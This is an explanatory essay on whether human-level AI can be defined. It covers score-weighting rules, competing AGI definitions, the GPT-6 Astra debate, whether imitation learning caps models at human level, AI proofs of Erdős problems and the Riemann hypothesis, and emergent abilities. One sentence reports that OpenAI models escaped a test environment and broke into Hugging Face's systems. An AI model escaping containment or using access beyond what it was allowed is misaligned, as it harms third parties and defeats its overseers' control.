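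Suppose that researchers test five abilities and set the average human score at 100 on each. A machine scores 200 for calculation, 110 for language, 60 for spatial reasoning, 30 for learning on the job and 10 for movement. Whether it has reached human level depends on how the researchers combine the scores:

| Rule | Machine's score | Compared with people (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all five abilities | 82 | Below |
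| Average without movement | 100 | Equal |
| Average with calculation counted twice | 102 | Slightly above |
| Average with scores above 100 reduced to 100 | 60 | Below |
| Weakest ability | 10 | Far below |

Every row describes the same machine. An employer has good reason to leave out movement when hiring for office work, but not when hiring a nurse. A plain average is appropriate only if a strength can make up for a weakness. That is sometimes true, but skill at calculation doesn't make up for a nurse's inability to lift a patient. For a job that requires all five abilities, the weakest one matters most.

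Most people would fail the rule that looks most cautious, which is to judge a machine by its weakest ability. The average score on each ability is 100, but few people reach 100 on all of them. If half of all people reached 100 on each ability, and the abilities were unrelated, only 1 person in 32 would reach it on all five. With ten abilities, only 1 in 1,024 would. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so more would pass, but many ordinary people would still be classed as below human level.

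*The Relativity of AGI* makes a similar argument formally. It argues that "this system is an AGI" is an incomplete statement, like "this town is to the left". To complete it, someone has to specify a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to measure performance, and how much time and computing power the system may use. The paper proves that a system can qualify under one mix of tasks and fail under another. It also proves that the highest score a system is guaranteed to reach under every possible mix is its score on its worst task. For the invented machine that score is 10, because a mix could consist only of movement.

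The paper overstates a further theorem, which it presents as showing that generality is fragile because an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop qualifying as an AGI. The theorem covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate. Its proof adds a little more of some task that the system fails. Suppose that an AGI may fail at 5% of tasks, and that a certain system fails at 1%. To push its failures above 5%, someone would have to give slightly more than 4% of the new mix to a task it always fails, which is not an arbitrarily small change. Generality is fragile in this sense only for a system that barely qualifies.

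The choice of mix also stops mattering if a machine does at least as well as people at every task, because when every score is 100 or more, so is every weighted average. Similarly, a machine that is worse than people at every task is below human level on any weighting. People would still have to agree on a list of tasks and on whom to compare the machine with. After that, they could disagree only about machines that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Every existing AI system is like this, so the problem is serious at present, but it does not make human-level AI impossible to define.

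### Definitions that set a line anyway

Morris and colleagues replace the single human level with several, each defined by comparison with adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system as well as the top 10%, and a "virtuoso" as well as the top 1%. With these levels, people can specify which part of the human range they mean. Even "competent" is a high standard, since the median skilled translator of Finnish is far better at it than nearly everybody on Earth.

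*A Definition of AGI* gives a system up to ten points for each ability and requires all 100 points for it to count as an AGI. Strength in one ability therefore cannot make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% could still have no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability. They say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the tests, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short. They leave out movement and touch because they want to measure mental rather than physical abilities.

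Hendrycks and colleagues also designed their definition to keep a system's strengths from hiding its weaknesses. They call it a "contortion" when a model rereads its records instead of remembering them, but someone who cares only about results might not mind. So people can disagree about a system's score even after agreeing on the list of abilities.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition gives more weight to work that people pay more for. A great deal of money came to depend on the term because Microsoft's special access to OpenAI's technology would end when OpenAI announced that it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the two companies revised their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any such announcement. Scientific American asks how the experts would decide.

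A panel can reach a verdict without a precise definition, just as a jury can decide whether a driver took reasonable care, and this is a sensible way to settle a contract. But two panels might disagree about the same machine without either being mistaken, so a verdict would settle the companies' rights but not what kind of machine it is. According to press reports cited in *A Definition of AGI*, the companies had earlier considered a simpler test, whether an AI could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

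Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and they find fault with every definition mentioned here. They object that human cognition is not general, so Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which is based on it, contradicts its own name. This objection is only to the word "general", and it no longer applies if the definition is for human-level AI. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter a great deal when a whole field is choosing its goal. That may be true, but a definition with a bad name can still draw the line in the right place.

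In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) trace the disagreement to people's values. They compare intelligence with health and well-being, which also depend on judgements about what is good for people. A definition based on paid work, for example, gives no weight to raising one's own children. They argue that a shared word creates an "illusion of consensus" among people who want different things, and that vague goals lead to claims nobody can refute. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals instead, and to involve more kinds of people in choosing them.

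People who hold this view are right that no measurement can show which abilities ought to count. But once people have chosen a list of tasks, whether a machine can do them is a question of fact. Similarly, people's values influence what they call healthy, but doctors can still find out whether a patient has pneumonia.

### GPT-6 Astra under different definitions

People argued about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI without first making this choice. Greg Brockman suggested that historians might date AGI to Astra's release and, according to the AGI Society, also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* adds that he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived was his second that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again,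 and again he's selling GPUs*. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* notes that he had recently treated the term as effectively meaningless. Both men had a commercial interest, since Astra is OpenAI's product and runs on Nvidia's chips.

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. OpenAI reported that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. Some other proposals involve abilities that nobody had directly tested in Astra, such as the coffee test, usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

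The comparison also gives a reason not to add together the achievements of different systems. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI published a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it, so crediting Astra with the proof would attribute one system's achievement to another.

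Assessments of whether Astra was AGI differed widely. Gary Marcus estimated that it might manage one or two of the ten tasks on his and Miles Brundage's list, well short of the eight they require. ARC Prize, whose puzzles Astra had nearly mastered, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The consultancy Forrester took the opposite view in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It accused critics of moving the goalposts and argued that several of Marcus's ten tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, so even a single researcher may use more than one standard.

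Forrester has a point about the list. If most people could not do eight of the ten tasks, then failing them does not show that a machine is below human level, although passing them would still be strong evidence that it is at or above that level. But Forrester's own verdict depends just as much on a choice of standard, so Marcus and Forrester could agree about all of Astra's test results and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general" in the name.

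### Heaps and blurred boundaries

Even if everyone agreed on one scale, it might have no exact point at which human level begins. The ancient Greeks had a puzzle about this, the sorites paradox, named after their word for a heap:

1. One grain of sand is not a heap.
2. Adding one grain never turns something that is not a heap into a heap.
3. So a million grains of sand are not a heap.

The same reasoning applies to machines. A machine that can do none of the things people do is not human-level, and learning one more task never seems to make it so. Repeating this step, we would conclude that even a machine that can do everything people do is not human-level. If we instead started with that machine and removed one task at a time, we would conclude that a pocket calculator is human-level.

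Both conclusions are absurd, so there must be a mistake, and philosophers disagree about where. Some think that a heap begins at an exact number of grains, but that nobody can find out what it is. Others think that truth comes in degrees. If there were 1,000 tasks, each new task might make "this machine is human-level" a thousandth truer, which is too little to notice, but all 1,000 together would take it from completely false to completely true. On a view called supervaluationism, a vague statement is true if it is true on every reasonable way of drawing the line, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

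On all these views, the line between narrow and human-level AI can be blurred and still exist, because some cases fall clearly on either side. Nobody can name the second at which day becomes night, but noon is day and midnight is night. Deep Blue was clearly not human-level, and a machine that matched people at everything clearly would be. So Chollet can call general intelligence a spectrum, and Chen and colleagues can accept that it has no bright line, without giving up their opinions about particular systems.

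However, this reply is less useful for machines than for heaps. People agree that more grains make something more of a heap and are unsure only how many it takes, but with an uneven machine they also disagree about what to count. Supervaluationism describes the invented machine well. If every rule in the table is reasonable, it is neither true nor false that the machine has reached human level, because some rules put it above the line and others below. A machine could improve for many years and still be in this grey area because one of its abilities remained weak. The systems people argue about today are in or near it.

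### Thresholds for particular abilities

Some people who study AI risk conclude that "human level" is the wrong thing to watch for. A machine's failure at some task is reassuring only if the danger depends on that task. The first chess programs to beat the best players probably had worse intuition than their opponents, but won because they could search so many moves ahead. Similarly, a machine's strengths might make it dangerous before it had everything a person would need to do the same harm.

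*A Definition of AGI* separates AGI from several abilities that matter in their own right, such as engineering a virus that could cause a pandemic, attacking a country's power grid or financial system, and surviving indefinitely without human help. Any of these could come before or after AGI. What an AI system does can matter to the people affected whether or not the system is human-level. In July 2026, for example, it emerged that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

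The same is true of benefits. Suppose machines could do 90% of the work in a research project almost instantly, and people took as long as before over the remaining 10%. The project would take a tenth of the time. If machines could do 99%, it would take a hundredth. Research could therefore become many times faster while machines still couldn't do some of what researchers do.

But tracking particular abilities does not entirely avoid the question of human level. To carry out research with no human help, a machine would have to be good enough at every essential part of the work, so its weakest relevant ability would still matter, though only within one profession. A list of dangerous abilities can also omit one that nobody has thought of, and a system that learns new skills quickly is more likely to acquire such an ability. So it is still important to know how general a system is, even if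 no single score can show whether it has reached human level.

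## Whether learning from people stops at human level

Language models start by learning to predict what people write, and they might not surpass people because they have nothing better to copy. This limit would fall at human level, whereas most others that people have proposed for machines could fall anywhere.

### What next-word training rewards

Engineers train a language model by giving it text and having it assign a probability to every possible next word. They then adjust it to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The loss for each word is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave that word. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the word, and it grows without limit as *q* approaches zero.

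Suppose that when a text asks for the capital of Australia, 70% of people write "Canberra" and 30% write "Sydney". A model that gives these answers probabilities of 70% and 30% has an average loss of

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61.

A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 99% is more accurate about geography, but its average loss is about 1.39, because its loss is high whenever somebody writes "Sydney". Probabilities of 70% and 30% give the lowest average loss because they match how often people write each answer. The same is true of every word in every context, so the best possible model by this measure writes each word exactly as often as people do, mistakes included.

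Predicting human text can still be harder than writing it. A textbook might print a long number followed by its two prime factors. The author picked the primes and multiplied them, which is easy, but a model reading from left to right has to find the primes from the product, which can be extremely hard. A perfect predictor would therefore be better than people at some things. If someone asked it for an essay, though, it would write the kind of essay people write, since that is what it predicts.

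### How an imitator can beat everyone it imitates

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies models that outperform every expert whose work they trained on. It first proves that exact imitation can't achieve this if each expert is equally likely to answer each question. The model then answers as a randomly chosen expert would, so its score is the average of theirs. If three experts score 80, 70 and 60, the model scores 70.

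The model can do better if it gives the experts' most common answer instead of copying their disagreements. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. A model trained on their answers learns what share of the judges chose each answer. If it answers in proportion to those shares, it is right 70% of the time, like each judge, but if it always gives the most common answer, it is right 78.4% of the time. With 101 such judges, always giving the most common answer would make it right more than 99.99% of the time.

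Engineers can make this change with a setting called temperature. Lowering it makes a model pick its most likely answer more often. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, it picks the first 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 98% of the time at 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained small language models on the written moves of about a billion games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty, and lost any game in which it failed five times to produce a legal move. At a temperature close to zero, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above any player they had learned from.

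The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. A weak player may make sensible moves for most of a game and then blunder, but different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move is often sound. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by about two percentage points in an average position, and by more than five in some.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because better players choose more similar moves, which leaves fewer individual mistakes to cancel out. Their measurements support this, but they could only compare positions that many players had reached, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

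Mistakes that people share do not cancel out. If a trick question fools most people and each judge has only a 40% chance of getting it right, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and the majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. A model that repeats the majority view would then be right less often than a person picked at random. Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could have devised.

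*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the removal of errors "skill denoising" and adds two other ways for an imitator to surpass the people it learns from, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". Selection means relying on different people for different questions. Doctors write most medical texts and lawyers write most legal ones, so even a faithful imitator of both would know more than either. The proof that an exact imitator cannot surpass the people it imitates does not apply here, because it assumes that the doctor and the lawyer are equally likely to answer any question.

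Generalization means combining what different people know to do something none of them could do. People sometimes make discoveries this way. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while others that didn't mention fish oil linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder. He suggested treating the disorder with fish oil. A model that has read both sets of papers is well placed to make such a connection. Abreu and colleagues studied these effects using simulated experts who each knew part of a network of facts, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped a model surpass its sources.

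### Training by trial and reward

Imitation is only one way to train a machine. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from the result of a game or from a program that checks each step of a proof. The score does not depend on what a person would have done, so it does not favour human-level performance.

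AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned the board game Go in this way. It started with the rules and random moves, and improved by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind also trained a similar network to predict the moves of strong human players. AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day, although the other network still predicted human moves better. A successor, AlphaZero, learned chess by the same method and, according to Zhang and colleagues, far surpassed the chess program Stockfish as it was at the time.

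Language models can't easily learn from scratch. A game-playing program that makes random moves still wins some games against another that does the same, but a program that writes random words will practically never produce a valid proof, so it gets no reward to learn from. Developers therefore train language models to imitate human writing first, then add reinforcement learning. Human level could become a limit again if the second stage only makes a model better at using what it learned from people.

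Yue and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that reinforcement learning does not extend a model's reasoning beyond what the original model could already do. They compared models before and after this training on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts.

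An invented example shows how this can happen. The first two columns give a model's chance of solving each of two problems in one attempt:

| | Easier problem | Harder problem | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more reliable on the easier problem, but it no longer uses the approach that occasionally worked on the harder one. Yue and colleagues also found that the original models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, did not give models new reasoning abilities, whereas training a model on the output of a stronger one did.

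Some of the extra problems the original models solved may have been lucky guesses. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, 200 random guesses will include it about 18% of the time. This is less of a concern for programming problems, where an attempt has to pass tests.

The finding that a model could already produce a line of reasoning can also mean little, because a language model gives some probability to every possible text, including proofs that nobody has found. If the chance of writing a certain proof is one in 10³⁰, nobody will ever see the model write it, and training that raised the chance to one in three would in effect have given the model a new ability. Yue and colleagues avoid this problem where the original model succeeds within a number of attempts that people can run. But their result does not rule out that longer or better training could make a practically impossible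 solution likely.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion when training follows a curriculum, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones. The order might matter because a model learns nothing from a set of attempts that earn no reward. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If practice on easier problems first raises that chance to one in a hundred, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success, and training can build on it. Each stage then starts from what the model learned in the previous stage, rather than from what it learned from people.

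### Solving problems that nobody had solved

Problems with no known solution are a good test of whether these systems can get beyond what people have written. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed many hundreds of problems, and by 2026 AI companies were regularly announcing solutions to some of them. It was hard to tell how impressive this was, because the problems vary greatly in difficulty and people publicise successes much more than failures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of attempts from January 2026 in which AI succeeded only 1–2% of the time, mostly on easier problems.

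In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to measure this properly for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked the 68 that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 still open. He included a problem only if a human who solved it could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. It had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

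Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. Astra disproved one statement with a counterexample for $218 and proved the other for $247. It solved three more problems in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. It solved the first two every time it tried, but two of the others only once in three attempts. Epoch spent more than $220,000 to get all five solutions, and 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed.

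A person who solved two of these 68 problems in 72 hours each would be famous, even though two out of 68 would be a low score on most tests. Mathematicians weren't given the same test, but they had left these problems unsolved for years. Having to write the proof in Lean also made the task harder. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, its written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the written version could cite.

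By 29 October 2026, the number of problems solved by people or machines had risen to 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. These results are harder to interpret than Epoch's own because they do not come from a fixed number of attempts on a fixed budget.

The most striking result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's model Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, after running several independent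 checkers.

According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, said before he had seen the proof, "I don't think any human was about to find this", as quoted in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. He may have been wrong, because Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft of a rival proof without AI. Mathematicians are still checking that draft, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

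A defender of the ceiling could say that such proofs only recombine human ideas, and some of them seem to. In October, an OpenAI model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that proof used many things that people "had toyed with" but had not managed to put together. His first impression of the later proof was that it was completely different, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. In April, GPT-5.4 Pro solved another Erdős problem in about 80 minutes. The mathematician Terence Tao said its work revealed a previously undescribed connection between two fields, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

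But human mathematicians also recombine ideas, and people call the result a discovery. If a machine can combine known ideas in ways that nobody who knew them had managed, its reliance on human writing has not kept it at human level. Imitation alone might still stop there, since developers also train current models with reinforcement learning, and we can't tell from the proofs how much each kind of training contributed.

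### Tasks that only people can judge

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a proof checker can score any number of attempts by the same standard, however persuasive they sound. Even so, SiliconANGLE (2026) notes of an earlier set of AI proofs that the proof checker Lean determines whether a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

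For many other tasks, such as writing a wise essay or giving kind advice to a grieving friend, no program can check the result, so people have to do all the judging. Developers can reward a model for the answers that human raters prefer, but the model then learns to produce what the raters like. If the best legal strategy looks foolish to everyone who rates it, training will steer the model away from it. Using a second AI system as the rater doesn't solve this problem if that system learned its standards from people.

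This limit lies at the level of human judgement, which is often higher than the level of human performance. Many people who couldn't write a good novel can recognise one, and a model could learn from their preferences to write better than any of them. This training would fail only where the model's work became too good for people to tell that it was better, or where they consistently preferred something worse.

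Sometimes people can't judge a decision themselves but can eventually score it by its results, such as whether a patient recovers or a business makes money. These results are much slower and less clear than the result of a game of Go. If a new treatment raises the survival rate from 50% to 52%, researchers would need almost 10,000 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games against itself in a few days, whereas a government that wants to know how a school reform affects adult earnings has to wait for the children to grow up.

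How much this matters depends on whether skill gained on tasks with a clear score carries over to tasks without one. Understanding AI raises the possibility that it mostly doesn't, so that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. That example doesn't test whether imitation has a ceiling at human level, because people can judge wedding planning, and a model that struggled with it would be below human level at that task. A better test would be work such as diplomacy or teaching, in which people can recognise competence but often disagree about excellence. If models trained mainly on proofs and programs also outperformed the best people at such work, as measured by treaties that hold or by what pupils remember years later, that would be strong evidence against the ceiling.

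## Whether intelligence has real thresholds

Human level would be a real boundary if intelligence changed in kind at that point, much as water on a stove gets steadily hotter and then boils at 100 °C. In that case, a machine could improve for years and still lack something that every person has, and its test scores might not show how close it was to the boundary.

### Universal computers

Computing has one threshold that nobody disputes. A machine that can only add one to a number in its memory or subtract one from it can't do much, because it goes through its list of instructions once and stops. A third instruction lets it jump to a different step in the list unless a chosen number in its memory is zero. If its memory can hold numbers of any size, the machine can then run any program that any computer can run, though it may take an extremely long time. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders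 of AI research, proved this in the 1960s.

Computer scientists call a machine *universal* if it can run every program, given enough time and memory. Devices below that threshold can run only some programs. No universal machine can run a program that another one can't, so there is no higher level of the same kind.

The threshold for universal computation is very low. One system that meets it is a row of squares, each containing a 0 or a 1, with a single rule for writing each new row beneath the last. A new square is 0 if the square above it and that square's right-hand neighbour are both 0, or if the square above it and both that square's neighbours are 1. Otherwise it is 1. Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that this rule is universal, meaning that with the right starting row, the later rows can carry out any computation.

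This threshold is far below human level. Cheap programmable calculators pass it, apart from their limited memory, and so does a person with pencil and paper. With enough extra memory and time, a computer from 1960 could run GPT-6 Astra, but nobody had the program then.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks there is another threshold, and that people are the only known beings to have crossed it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can create any explanation that anything can create. He argues that a universal computer could carry out any mind's computations, including an alien's. People can carry out any computation too, if they have tools to make up for their limited speed and memory. So he thinks people could, in principle, understand anything that any other being could.

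Deutsch points out that other systems have become universal through a small change. A script with a separate sign for each word needs a new sign for each new word, but an alphabet can spell words that don't exist yet. He thinks a similar change in human evolution produced a property that a system either has or lacks. In his view, apes lack it, and so do present AI systems, however well they do on tests. A machine that had it might think much faster than people and remember much more, but its intelligence would not be of a higher kind.

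Deutsch is confident that some program would turn an ordinary computer into a universal explainer, because brains are physical. But he thinks nobody will find that program until philosophers understand how people create explanations. He has said that hoping for it to emerge from improvements to existing software is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if builders make them tall enough.

One objection is that differences in speed and memory can matter as much as a difference in kind. If a machine proved a theorem in ten million lines, a mathematician who spent a minute on each line, eight hours a day, would need 57 years to read the proof. Deutsch can reply that people use computers to extend their speed and memory, and that a shorter explanation may exist. But if a machine could find and use thousands of such proofs a day, being able to follow any of them in principle would be of little practical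 help to people.

The argument also has a gap, because being able to carry out any computation does not guarantee understanding what it produces. Searle's man in the Chinese Room carries out every step of the program and learns no Chinese. Creating an explanation takes more than understanding one, because someone has to think of it. Deutsch may be right that people can create explanations without limit, but this does not follow from the universality of computation, which a cheap calculator also has.

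A more practical difficulty is that there is no agreed test. Deutsch denies that anyone can define the property by behaviour alone, because what matters is whether the system created the knowledge in its answers or got it from its programmers. In a 2025 conversation with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he accepted that a model would convince him if it worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Nearly every person would fail that test, so a machine's failure would not show that it lacks what ordinary people have. Without an easier test, Deutsch's line predicts no failure that would separate machines from ordinary people.

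### Sudden gains in language models

For a time, measurements of language models seemed to show thresholds. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost no three-digit additions and subtractions right, but those with 13 billion or more did much better. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

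Another of their examples shows how easily a threshold can be mistaken for a permanent limit. In a test called Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM later did better than chance without the changes GPT-3's developers had suggested.

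In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the way researchers score a test can create a jump where ability is improving smoothly. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and that it gets credit only if all ten are right:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
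|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises gradually and the last one steeply, though both describe the same models. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete all ten steps about once in a thousand attempts, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on GPT-3 and related models. The models seemed to learn four-digit addition suddenly when only a perfect answer counted, but improved gradually when the researchers counted how many digits were wrong. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on the original measure. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if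 the model ranks the correct option highest. The researchers also made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough measure.

They did not claim that every jump is an illusion, and later work suggests that some are real. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models of different sizes and compared them by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024). Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of questions, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exams and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, which means they gave the correct next word a typical probability of 11%.

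Du and colleagues then scored the two exams by the probability the models gave to the right answer, which can rise smoothly. The threshold was still there, so harsh scoring can't explain it. But it is more like a bend than a jump, because scores rose gradually once the loss was below 2.2. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several smooth measures changed abruptly at the same point in training, though only in small models. A textbook account, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), says it is still contested whether these abilities appear suddenly.

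Even if all the reported jumps are real, they do not show where human-level AI begins. The thresholds that Wei and colleagues listed range from 40 million to 540 billion parameters, depending on the task. Most mark the point where a model first beats random guessing or a technique starts to help, and performance there is well below a competent person's. Better training data can also lower a threshold by giving a smaller model the same ability.

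A jump that comes from the scoring can still matter to users. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the choice of measure also depends on what counts as mastering the task. An accountant who gets nine steps out of ten right still produces a wrong tax return. A machine that slowly becomes more reliable at each step may therefore seem to become employable all at once, and to the employer this is a real change.

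### From apes to people

The most dramatic apparent threshold in the history of intelligence lies between apes and people. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor a few million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, yet only humans have built cities and laboratories. If a small change to an ape's brain made this possible, a small change to an AI system might also greatly expand what it can do.

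In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tasks about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging quantities, the children and the chimpanzees got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as learning from a demonstration or understanding what someone was pointing at, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that. Human experimenters tested all of them, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage on the social tasks. But if people had a general advantage in intelligence from birth, the children should have done better on the physical tasks too.

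Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that young children are especially good at learning from others, which lets them acquire their group's skills. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) similarly connects human achievement with the enormous communities of knowledge that language makes possible. On this explanation, people built laboratories because each generation started with what earlier ones had learned.

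Arithmetic shows how a slight improvement in copying could have a large effect. Suppose each generation passes on a fixed share of the techniques it knows, and the next generation adds ten of its own. If each passes on half, the group will end up with 20 techniques. If each passes on 90%, the total will be 100, and at 99% it will be 1,000. Now suppose knowledge also helps people invent, so that each generation adds one more technique for every 20 that the previous one had. The total will then grow without limit once each generation passes on at least 95%.

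That is a real threshold, and two species with nearly identical brains could be on opposite sides of it. But it applies to groups. A person who grew up alone on an island would reinvent very little. Language models also start with much of what people have written down, so they do not start below this threshold as apes do. The explanation gives no reason to expect a particular machine to change suddenly when it reaches the level of a particular person.

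The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that the jump from apes to people need not recur in AI. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science or technology, so easy improvements to those skills could go unused for millions of years. Once such skills began to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, many of the improvements could evolve in quick succession. AI developers want useful systems from the beginning, so they should find the easy improvements early. Somebody will probably build a machine that is fairly good at research before anyone builds one that is brilliant at it.

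This is a good reason not to treat human evolution as a forecast, but it doesn't guarantee smooth progress. Developers can select only for what they measure, and much of a language model's training rewards it for predicting text. If an ability adds little to the measured score until several parts are in place, developers may neglect it just as evolution did. Christiano's argument is strongest for abilities that customers already pay for, such as programming, because many companies are looking for even small improvements in them.

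### How wide the human range is

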